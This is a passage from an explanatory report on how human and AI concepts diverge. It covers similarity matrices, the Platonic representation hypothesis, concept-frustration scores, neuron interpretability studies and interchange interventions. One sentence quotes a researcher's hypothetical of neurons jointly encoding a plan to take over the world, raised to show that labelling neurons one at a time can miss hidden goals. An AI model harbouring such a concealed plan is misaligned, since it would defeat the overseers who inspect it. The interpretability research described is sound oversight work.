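Some decline is expected because longer sums give more chances for error. If every digit carried the same independent risk of error, a model that was right 90% of the time with 5 digits would be right 48% of the time with 35. Qwen3-32B's 39% is not far below that, so accumulated errors could explain much of its decline. The same calculation predicts 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none right. Its risk of error per digit must have grown with length, though this does not show that it was following some other definite rule.

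The recorded steps were often a poor guide to how a model had reached its answer. For 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen3-32B removed the digits correctly but wrote down 0 at every step. Its final record implied a total of 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 24 of its 90 correct sums with five-digit numbers came with a correct record. A correct answer therefore didn't show that the model had followed the rule, nor did an incorrect record show that it couldn't add.

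These results describe particular models under restrictive conditions. The researchers switched off the mode in which Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, limited answer length and did not provide a calculator. They accept that tools or training on intermediate steps could extend the range of numbers models handle correctly. The word problems came from a public collection that may have been in the training data, and the researchers told the models which quantities to treat as variables.

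The tests still separate abilities that a single accuracy score combines, which helps to locate a failure. The sceptic's argument applies to them too, because 214 formulas are also a finite sample.

### Consistent concepts that pass

A system that consistently follows an unintended concept gets a perfect incoherence score. Consider Pareto optimality, one of the game theory concepts in the 2025 benchmark. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. Suppose that a model recites this definition but actually applies the term only to outcomes with the largest total payoff. Two players can choose among three outcomes:

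| Payoffs to the two players | Pareto optimal? | Largest total? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | yes | yes |
| 3 and 3 | no | no |
| 7 and 0 | yes | no |

When asked for an instance, the model offers 4 and 4, which is correct because an outcome with the largest total is always Pareto optimal. When asked for a non-instance, it might offer 3 and 3, which is also correct, and it classifies both the same way when asked about them later. It could also offer 7 and 0 as a non-instance and classify it consistently, and only someone who knew the intended concept would notice the error. People who relied on that answer would wrongly conclude that one player could gain without the other losing, when any change that helps the second player lowers the first player's payoff by at least 3.

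External questions reveal this divergence only if they include a case like 7 and 0. If two concepts give different answers on 5% of the questions an examiner might ask, ten randomly chosen questions have about a 60% chance of missing the difference. An examiner who suspects the "largest total" reading can immediately write a question that distinguishes the two concepts. Examiners can also look for such questions among new inputs on which networks that fit the same data give different answers.

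A keystone set for machines would have to rule out every wrong interpretation a machine might have. Such a set exists for the readers that learned digits from odd and even sums, but it has to include all ten digits. Nobody has a list of the wrong interpretations a language model might have of "Pareto optimal".

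## Comparing how people and models organise concepts

Researchers can compare how a person and a model relate many items to one another, which may reveal differences that nobody suspected. A more targeted test, such as a question about one payoff table, can expose a wrong reading of "Pareto optimal", but only if an examiner thinks to ask it.

### Similarity matrices

Researchers first choose a set of items and collect data on them from both sides, such as people's ratings of how alike each pair is and a model's activation for each item. They then make a table for each side, called a similarity matrix, with a row and a column for every item. For activations, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

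*S*(*i*, *j*) = (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / (|*h*ᵢ| |*h*ⱼ|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers correlate the entries above the diagonal of one similarity table with the matching entries of the other. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Associations to Activations* that this method, representational similarity analysis, can compare behaviour with activations because it never matches up the vectors' coordinates.

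Suppose two systems both label a whale and a cow as mammals and a shark as a fish, but rate their similarity differently.

| Pair | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Whale and cow | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Whale and shark | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cow and shark | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The labels agree on every animal, but the correlation between the two columns is only 0.04. System A seems to group animals by ancestry and System B by where they live. If a new virus appeared in whales, System A might recommend testing cows next, and System B sharks. (Three pairs are too few for a reliable correlation, so real studies use many more items.)

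The same method gives mixed results on the driving networks that stop for pedestrians and red lights. Here the items are the four road situations, and the distance between two situations is how many of the network's two concepts change from one to the other.

| Pair of situations | Intended concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither, pedestrian only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither, red light only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
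| Neither, both | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only, red light only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pedestrian only, both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red light only, both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with intended | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison detects the merged network, even though its actions were always correct. But it gives the swapped network a perfect score, because exchanging two names leaves all the distances unchanged. A similarity matrix describes only how items relate to one another, so someone still has to check which item or concept each name refers to.

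A score also needs a benchmark, since people don't fully agree with each other. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) splits its human participants into two groups and uses the match between them as an upper bound for the models' scores. The choice of measure matters too. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that a given measure isn't guaranteed in advance to capture the structure that matters psychologically.

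### Different judgments and different representations

In *Dimensions of Disagreement*, Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) distinguish disagreeing about an object from representing it differently. They call the first "divergence" and measure it as a distance between judgments. If Galileo gives probability *P*_G(*S*) to the claim that the sun is at the centre of the universe, and Pope Urban gives it *P*_U(*S*), their divergence on that claim is |*P*_G(*S*) − *P*_U(*S*)|. Oktar and colleagues call the second "misalignment" and usually measure it by correlating similarity judgments. Conceptual divergence between a machine and a person is therefore closer to what they call "misalignment" than to what they call "divergence".

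People can make the same predictions using different models of the world, or share a belief and still disagree about what to do. Models with the sun at the centre and models with the earth at the centre made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky. Someone who compared Galileo and the Pope only on the dates of eclipses would have concluded that they agreed. Two people may also both believe that scientific research produced vaccines but disagree about making them compulsory, because one of them distrusts academic research. This second case depends on what researchers measure, since a study of only their beliefs about where vaccines come from would find them aligned, while a fuller comparison would include trust.

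More data does not always reveal that two systems represent the world differently. Stars look the same size all year, and astronomers took this as confirmation whether they believed the earth or the sun was at the centre. The stars could stay at the same distance from a central earth, or be too far away for the earth's motion to matter. Observations of Venus did separate the two theories. Oktar and colleagues also worry that training chatbots on people's ratings could remove visible disagreements that might have helped an examiner infer a different representation.

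### Human structure across tasks

If someone has a stable set of concepts, different ways of measuring it should give similar results. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They used 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians, and three tasks:

- Listing features of each item and checking which features apply to which items.
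- Choosing which of two items is more similar to a third.
- Rating the similarity of every pair from 1 to 7.

The feature lists came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, and the other answers from English-speaking workers in the United States. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map on which similar items are close together. They then aligned pairs of maps as closely as possible and measured how much of the variation in one map the other explained. They did the same with GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020.

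| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

The human maps agreed well despite differences in task, language and country, but GPT-3's maps did not. Suresh and colleagues suggested that such a model might have no stable core of concepts behind its answers. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning improved the agreement between tasks for only some of the models they tried.

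Most of the mismatch came from GPT-3's ratings. Its feature lists explained 89% of the variation in the human feature map, while its ratings explained only 51% of the variation in the human ratings map. GPT-3 might have had fairly human concepts but been bad at rating similarity on a seven-point scale. The choice of items also made agreement easier, because any method that separates tools from reptiles gets much of the map right. A set of only reptiles would have been a harder test for both models and people.

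### Current language models

Newer studies cover many more models and items, but they mostly measure how well a model matches people on one task. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models with questions such as which of two things is more similar to a lion. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects. The study compared the resulting similarity maps with one based on 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people.

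Training a model to follow instructions was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Larger models also matched people better, but size made no clear difference once the analysis controlled for other properties, such as layer width. Models trained on images as well as text did no better than the rest. Stronger models were not always more human-like. A later version of the study added GPT-5.4, which matched people less well than several open models with much lower scores on a reasoning benchmark. Even FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, did notably well.

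The ranking can change with other items and measures. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-70B's internal vectors predicted people's similarity ratings better than FastText did. Studdiford and colleagues used the model's answers instead of its internal vectors.

Some mismatches may arise because people and models interpret the word "similar" differently, rather than because their concepts differ. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while language models chose "rat" and "dishwasher". People seemed to choose things that go together, while models seemed to choose things of the same type. The paper presents this as a possibility suggested by a few examples. If so, a model could have an ordinary concept of a cat and still get a low score because it understood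 the question differently.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the three-task experiment on current models, so it is unclear whether their answers now fit together as well as people's. In a related study, Schiekiera and colleagues gave eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters two tasks using 5,000 nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most closely related to a given word from a list of 16. In the other, it named five words it associated with a given word. They then compared the map from each task with the model's activations.

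The average correlation was 0.43 for the choices and 0.18 for the free associations. Both sets of answers came from the same models, and the researchers attribute the gap to the data rather than to the models organising words differently in different tasks. When a model can answer with any word, two related nouns may have few answers in common, which makes their similarity hard to estimate. GPT-3's inconsistent maps might have had a similar cause, so a new three-task experiment should also repeat each task to measure how reliable each one is on its own.

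### Chess concepts from layer to layer

Chess players have clear strategic concepts, but chess programs can play very well without being taught them. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looks for six of these concepts in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They include control of the centre, open lines for long-range pieces, and the knight outpost, which is a knight protected by a pawn deep in the opponent's territory.

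The researchers used existing collections of ordinary chess positions and also built a set of 240 positions from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting back row. Strong players annotated 40 positions for each concept. Because memorised openings are useless in Chess960, it tests whether a concept carries over to unfamiliar positions. The researchers trained probes on activations from layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the 18-layer model to tell positions with a concept from those without it.

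In the early layers, the probes were up to 85% accurate, but by layer 15 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would give about 50%. Probes trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960. For knight outposts, the best method scored 83.6% on ordinary positions and 72.4% on Chess960. The paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations" and that the model relies on memorised patterns.

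The fall in accuracy has at least two other possible explanations. First, the deeper layers might encode the same concept in another form. Suppose an early layer marks an outpost with one large number, and a late layer marks it by giving two numbers the same sign. A probe that computes a weighted sum can detect the first code but not the second, even though both pick out the same positions. Second, the model might have finished using the concept. Two of the three probes read only the activation at the token for the chosen move. Near the end of the network, the model has to use that activation to estimate how good the move is, and the activation may no longer contain the concepts behind that estimate.

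The third probe read the activations at all 79 tokens and could detect some patterns that a weighted sum would miss. It showed the same decline, but that does not rule out the two explanations, because on ordinary positions it scored lower than logistic regression, one of the simpler probes, for every concept (62% against 80% for knight outposts). With suitable weights, it could have made the same decisions as logistic regression, so its lower scores must reflect how well it learned as well as what information was there. A low score from this probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

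High accuracy in the early layers is also ambiguous, because those layers are close to the description of the board and a probe might detect "knight outpost" just from the squares that certain pieces occupy. Training the same probe on the board description would show how much the network had added. Schiekiera and colleagues also found that the best layer depends on how researchers extract the activations. The activations matched the models' choices best about 30% of the way through the network when a word appeared in a short prompt about it, and about 72% of the way through when the researchers averaged over 50 natural sentences.

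The chess study shows that these probes found human concepts harder to read in deeper layers. It doesn't show that better players have less human concepts, because all the layers belong to one model. Evidence for a foreign concept would have to identify something the deep layers represent, show that it groups positions differently from human concepts, and show that it affects the model's moves. (Other researchers have looked for new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.)

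### Do networks converge on one representation?

If capable networks all came to organise the world in the same way, foreign concepts might become rarer as models improved. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who know the world only by the shadows it casts on the wall. In this comparison, images and text are two sets of shadows of the same events.

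They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which each kind of observation records every event without loss. A network that learns which observations occur close together will, under certain conditions, give them vectors whose product equals

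log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

plus a constant, where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together. If images and captions both recorded events without loss, these probabilities would be the same for both, so the two networks would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Like the theorems on natural latents, the result depends on what the two sides' observations have in common.

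For their main experiment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision network and the ten captions that a language model placed closest to that image's caption. They then calculated what fraction of the two sets matched. Better language models matched the vision networks more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

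Later studies disagree about how much of this agreement is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still matched in which items were close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction may have removed the overall convergence, because it used the highest score across many layers.

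*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, there may be only a few other cars, so a vision network and a language model will both match a photograph of a car to those. Among millions, the vision network can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

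*From Plato to Aristotle* attributes at least part of this fall to the measure, since ten neighbours cover a smaller region as the collection grows. But pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure can detect fine agreement when it exists. When Koepke and colleagues looked at the closest 1% of items instead of the closest ten, agreement between images and text stayed stable. Longer captions brought images and text closer together, but the improvement levelled off after 100 to 250 words. The evidence best supports shared broad categories, with the details arranged differently within them.

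Even the similarities may reflect human choices more than reality. Most of these networks learn from photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. These data mainly describe objects and events at the scale of human life, and divide them up in ways that suit human purposes. Networks trained on them could converge on the human picture of the world even if others are possible. Shared designs also make networks more alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained parameters were more similar to one another than trained models were.

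Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim to build human-like systems, and that a system built for one narrow purpose might not converge with others. Both explanations predict that a language model and an image classifier will share broad categories such as "animal" and "vehicle". Their predictions differ for systems that learn mainly from data unlike anything people perceive, such as measurements of molecules. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that these systems will also converge if they are capable and general enough, while the explanation based on human data gives no reason to expect it. Experiments on networks that all learned from photographs and web text can't show which explanation is right.

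Even if networks agreed with one another, they might not agree with people, because several networks can learn the same shortcut, as the digit readers could. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also applies to this debate the familiar objection that correlations alone cannot establish what representations are about.

### Rare cases

A similarity score can look good even when a system fails in every case of some rare kind, and the same is true of the averaged errors in the theorems on natural latents. Suppose researchers compare a human driver with a car on 1,000 street scenes. The driver sees a pedestrian in 500 of them, ten of which show jaywalkers. The car classifies every scene as the driver does, except that it sees no pedestrian in the ten jaywalker scenes. Let the similarity of two scenes be 1 if a system puts them in the same class and 0 if it doesn't. The driver and the car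 then differ on every pair that combines a jaywalker scene with one of the other 990 scenes, which is 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs, or about 2%. The correlation between the driver's and the car's similarity matrices is still 0.96.

Comparing one row at a time would reveal the problem. For a scene with a jaywalker, the correlation between the driver's row and the car's is about −0.98, because the car groups that scene with the empty roads. Studdiford and colleagues did a similar analysis for individual words and found that models matched people less well on words with several meanings.

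Row-by-row comparison works only if the items include rare cases, but many studies use the names of concepts as items. These studies can show that a model places "banjo" near "guitar" and far from "lion", as people do, but they don't test which unusual instruments the model would classify as banjos. Similarly, a self-driving car's model could place "pedestrian" near all the expected words, such as "cyclist" and "crosswalk", but never apply it to a jaywalker.

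## Searching a model's internal features for missing or misnamed concepts

A similarity score compares people and models on items and concepts that researchers chose. Researchers with access to a network's activations can also look for features that match none of those concepts, or that respond to something other than what their labels suggest. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for detecting a missing concept and introduces the method with a story.

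A traveller believes the earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. On the surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But when the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, and without the concept of depth, the traveller cannot explain why. Parisini and colleagues call depth a frustrating concept because it makes the known concepts behave in a way that contradicts the traveller's beliefs about them.

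### Measuring the conflict

The test uses three models trained on the same activations. A concept bottleneck model provides a direction for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides directions for unlabelled features. An ordinary classifier, which can use any information in the activations, shows which changes to them affect the answer.

Two directions can have a high cosine similarity because of differences that don't matter for the task, so Parisini and colleagues weight the comparison by the classifier's answers. For an activation *h*, let *p* be the probability the classifier gives to "yes". Let *g* be the gradient of its score, which records how much a small change in each entry of *h* would raise or lower that score. They average over activations where the classifier is unsure, with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8:

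F = average of *p*(1 − *p*) *g* *g*ᵀ

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u*ᵀ F *v*) / √((*u*ᵀ F *u*)(*v*ᵀ F *v*))

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if small steps along *u* and *v* tend to move the classifier's answer in the same direction, and negative if in opposite directions.

Two known concepts *A* and *B* and an unlabelled feature *U* are frustrated if

sign of similarity(*A*, *B*) ≠ sign of [similarity(*A*, *U*) × similarity(*B*, *U*)].

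If *A* and *B* both oppose *U*, we would expect them to agree with each other, so they conflict with that expectation if they also oppose each other. The term "frustrated" comes from physics, where three magnets in a triangle are frustrated if every pair tends to point in opposite directions, because no arrangement can satisfy all three pairs.

For example, suppose that *A* and *B* have a similarity of −0.2, and that their similarities to *U* are −0.7 and −0.5. The product of the last two is +0.35, which conflicts with the negative sign of −0.2, so the frustration is 0.35. For each pair of known concepts, the researchers use the conflicting feature with the largest product, or score the pair 0 if no feature conflicts. With *k* known concepts, the global score is the average over all pairs:

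global score = [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] × (sum of the pairs' frustration)

If three known concepts form pairs that score 0.35, 0.10 and 0, the global score is 0.15.

Parisini and colleagues give the range of the score as 0 to 1, but it cannot exceed one half. Three directions cannot all point far away from one another, so if *A* and *B* have a similarity of −*s*, their frustration is at most (1 − *s*)/2. The maximum is 0.4 when the similarity is −0.2 and 0.2 when it is −0.6. The same limit applies to concepts that agree. The maximum score is therefore lowest for the most strongly related pairs of concepts.

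### Buried treasure, sarcasm and seabirds

Parisini and colleagues first tested the score on a simulated treasure hunt. The models received a signal encoding the treasure's location and predicted whether the treasure lay within a fixed distance of the traveller. The known concepts were the distances to the two poles. Greater depth shortened both distances in a round world but changed neither in a flat one. Across 50 simulations of each geometry, the task-weighted score was higher in the round world (*p* = 0.0054, where *p* is now the probability of a difference at least this large if the geometry had no effect). A version using ordinary cosine similarity showed no clear difference (*p* = 0.118).

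The first result may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tried five ranges for the classifier's uncertainty and chose the one that best separated the two worlds, though the other four gave similar results. The second result doesn't prove that the ordinary score misses frustration, since a larger experiment might have shown a difference.

In the flat world, the score would miss the traveller's lack of a concept of depth. Depth still affects whether the treasure is within reach, but it causes no conflict because it is unrelated to the two known distances. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a list of concepts is complete.

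A missing concept can lower accuracy even in a very simple task. Parisini and colleagues derive a formula for the best accuracy that the known concepts alone allow. Suppose the answer is yes when a known quantity *K* plus a hidden quantity *U* is positive. *K* follows a bell curve with variance 1, and *U* equals *bK* plus independent noise with the same distribution. The formula then reduces to

best accuracy = ½ + arctan(|1 + *b*|) / π.

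If *K* and *U* are unrelated (*b* = 0), the best accuracy is 75%. It rises to 81% if *b* is 0.5, because *K* then also gives information about *U*, and falls to 65% if *b* is −0.5, because *K* and *U* then tend to cancel.

In 600 larger simulated datasets, the researchers made the hidden concepts reinforce the relationships among the known concepts, oppose them, or do neither. When the hidden concepts opposed those relationships, concept bottleneck models gave worse answers and predicted the known concepts less accurately. The unrestricted classifier did about as well as when the hidden concepts reinforced the relationships, so the task was not harder. The task-weighted score was higher in the opposed datasets, while the ordinary score did not reliably distinguish them from the others.

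On these datasets, however, a better classifier might have given a lower score even though the same concepts were missing. The answers depended on a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise, so the gradient of the best possible classifier would always point in the same direction. Every similarity would then be exactly 1 or −1, and the signs could never conflict. Any frustration must therefore have come from the trained classifier's differences from this ideal.

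Parisini and colleagues then tested the score on real data. In the language task, a model had to identify sarcastic headlines in a set of 28,000. Its known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the researchers left out a third, the intensity of sentiment. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, but intensity rose with both. In the vision task, a model had to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. Its known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. The known concepts tended to occur together, but the solid pattern was more common with white upperparts and less common with a gull-like shape.

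For each task, the researchers trained one model with the two known concepts and another with all three, and compared both with the same sparse autoencoder. Adding the third concept changed the directions the model learned for the original two and reduced their frustration (*p* = 0.0488 in both tasks). The ordinary score did not change significantly. The evidence is modest because each comparison used ten training runs on overlapping parts of the data.

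The researchers had also chosen the concepts because they knew how those concepts were related. The experiments show that adding a missing concept can lower the score, but not that the score can lead anyone to a concept they didn't already know. To test that, researchers would have to start from the most frustrating unlabelled feature, work out what it responds to, and see whether adding it lowered the score. The concept they found might also turn out to be familiar. People already have a concept of emotional intensity, for example, and the first model lacked it only because the researchers had left it out.

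The score depends on the task, the sparse autoencoder and the list of human concepts. Positive and negative sentiment might relate differently in a model that predicts star ratings. Another autoencoder might split a feature in two or miss it. The score uses the largest conflict, and larger autoencoders have more features that could conflict by chance, so scores from autoencoders of different sizes aren't directly comparable. Adding a human concept creates new pairs and changes the average even if the other directions stay the same.

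The score would not change if someone swapped two names, such as "positive" and "negative", and the same is true of a comparison of similarity matrices. To find a wrong name, an examiner has to check what activates the feature.

### Comparing components with a list of concepts

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate this kind of check for image models. They collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly, crop them to the relevant part, and pass the crops to CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same vector space. They average the resulting vectors to represent the neuron's meaning, and can compare this average with the vector for any word or phrase. In their experiments, about 30 images per neuron were enough for a stable average.

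To audit a model, an examiner writes one list of valid concepts and another of spurious ones. A neuron's score for each list is its highest similarity to any concept on that list. For the classifier that confused wolves with snow, the valid list might include "grey fur" and "pointed ears", and the spurious list "snow". A neuron that matched "snow" would be a warning. Dreyer and colleagues also estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular prediction, since a snow neuron does little harm if the classifier doesn't use it. They used the method to check whether a skin-cancer classifier relied on the signs that doctors look for.

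Unlike a probe, SemanticLens covers every neuron, including those that match neither list. Dreyer and colleagues call the concepts these neurons encode "unexpected", and an examiner can look at the images that activate each neuron most strongly.

The method runs without human input, so it can cover a whole network, but it relies on CLIP to identify what the images have in common. It also uses only the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron that responds to people on crosswalks but never to jaywalkers could match "pedestrian" on the valid list very well, because all its top images show pedestrians. Averaging can also hide a pattern. If half of a neuron's top images show cats and half show cars, their average might not resemble either. The neuron might then seem to have a foreign concept when the examiner had only failed to find the right description.

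### The neuron for cats and cars

A neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) gave it as an example of a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so unrelated concepts share a neuron. Polysemanticity is a major reason researchers turned from studying individual neurons to using sparse autoencoders.

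In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who had helped to make the neuron famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this and other well-known examples. He says the neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped things, such as a cat's face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that it responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. It does not respond to a Dobermann's face, according to the Hindustan Times, which is evidence against describing it as a detector of animal faces.

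If Cammarata is right, this neuron is not evidence that the network had a concept people lack. People have a concept of pointed shapes, but researchers had been looking for an object. He later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. This leaves open whether it would respond as strongly to a plain V as to a cat's face with the same outline. If it would not, "V shape" is only part of the right description.

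Some language-model neurons look even stranger at first. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr". He also describes a neuron that learned to respond to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this spread to related cases recursive generalisation, and thinks it explains most of what looked like superposition.

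The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. Italy produces all four, though the list looks arbitrary at first. No single English word names this category, but people can easily describe it, so it isn't alien content.

However, a clever enough interpreter could find something in common between almost any set of examples. The V-shape description is more credible if it correctly predicts how the neuron will respond to new pictures, especially ones for which rival descriptions predict different responses. A round-faced cat and a pointed object that is neither an animal nor a vehicle would be good tests.

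### How many neurons people can describe

Cammarata's figures for language models are much higher than those from his earlier work at OpenAI.

| Model and year of the count | What Cammarata counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | neurons interpretable by his team's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
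| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A neuron has two poles because its strongly positive and strongly negative values can play different roles. As thezvi points out, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood all changed. The two GPT-2 XL rows cover the same model, but they also use different standards.

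Cammarata accepts that the exact figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The software he used for the audit also made mistakes. It reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs, partly because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron often predicted "boat" as the next word.

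In November, Goodfire published a more detailed study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and then tested the descriptions. A second model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, so it can miss subtle divergences. A neuron for people on crosswalks would pass under the description "pedestrians", because random text rarely mentions either. Passages about jaywalkers would test that description much better, because they describe pedestrians who aren't on crosswalks.

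In another, harder test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model worse at predicting text. They then replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that the replacement could in principle repair, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons do for the model. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

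*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from researchers outside Goodfire, also supports studying neurons directly. It reports that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If neurons are good units of analysis, researchers could also use them to calculate concept frustration. The score would then not depend on a particular autoencoder, but it would still depend on the task and the list of human concepts.

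*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in response to prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in response to prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John, so someone who relied on it would have misnamed the neuron, even though its effect on these answers is easy to state.

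### What a partial description can guarantee

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Later work by Tigges and colleagues answers part of that criticism by testing written descriptions on new text.

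Nanda also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his example, as the Hindustan Times relates it, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Even if both labels were accurate, an examiner who read them separately would miss the plan.

High coverage of individual neurons can also leave many combinations unexplained. If examiners have correctly described 90% of neurons, and a behaviour depends on ten neurons chosen at random, the chance that they have described all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models is currently understood, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His estimate and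 Cammarata's 90% are compatible, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the network combines them to produce an answer.

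## Testing concepts by changing a model's internal state

A correct description of what activates a neuron doesn't show that the network uses that neuron. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model that writes correct English. The neuron has the value −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, even though the neuron has no effect on the model's outputs. Activations in real models also contain information that doesn't affect a given answer.

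To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change the part of the activation they think carries it, run the rest of the network as usual, and check whether the answer changes as it should. Changing the extra neuron from −1 to +1 doesn't change the answer, so the model doesn't use that neuron.

### Copying a concept from one run to another

An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation with the values the network computed for a different input. Suppose researchers think that a network adds two-digit numbers as children learn to, by adding the ones, carrying 1 if the result is more than 9, and then adding the tens. They can test for the carry like this:

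1. Run the network on a base input, 27 + 64. The ones add up to 11, so the carry is 1, and the network answers 91.
2. Run it on a source input, 18 + 11, where the carry is 0. Record the part of the activation that is supposed to hold the carry.
3. Run 27 + 64 again, but replace that part of the activation with the recorded values.
4. Make the same change in the human-readable algorithm. The ones digit is still 1, but the tens are now 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so the algorithm predicts 81.
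5. Compare the network's new answer with 81.

If the network still answers 91, the copied part probably didn't control the carry. If it answers 29, the copied part held much more than the carry. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers that match the prediction.

This test can detect unintended concepts in the driving network even when all its actions are correct. An engineer takes the network's output for one concept in one road situation (the source), copies it into another situation (the base), and compares the resulting action with the designers' rule. With four possible sources, four possible bases and two concepts, there are 32 interventions.

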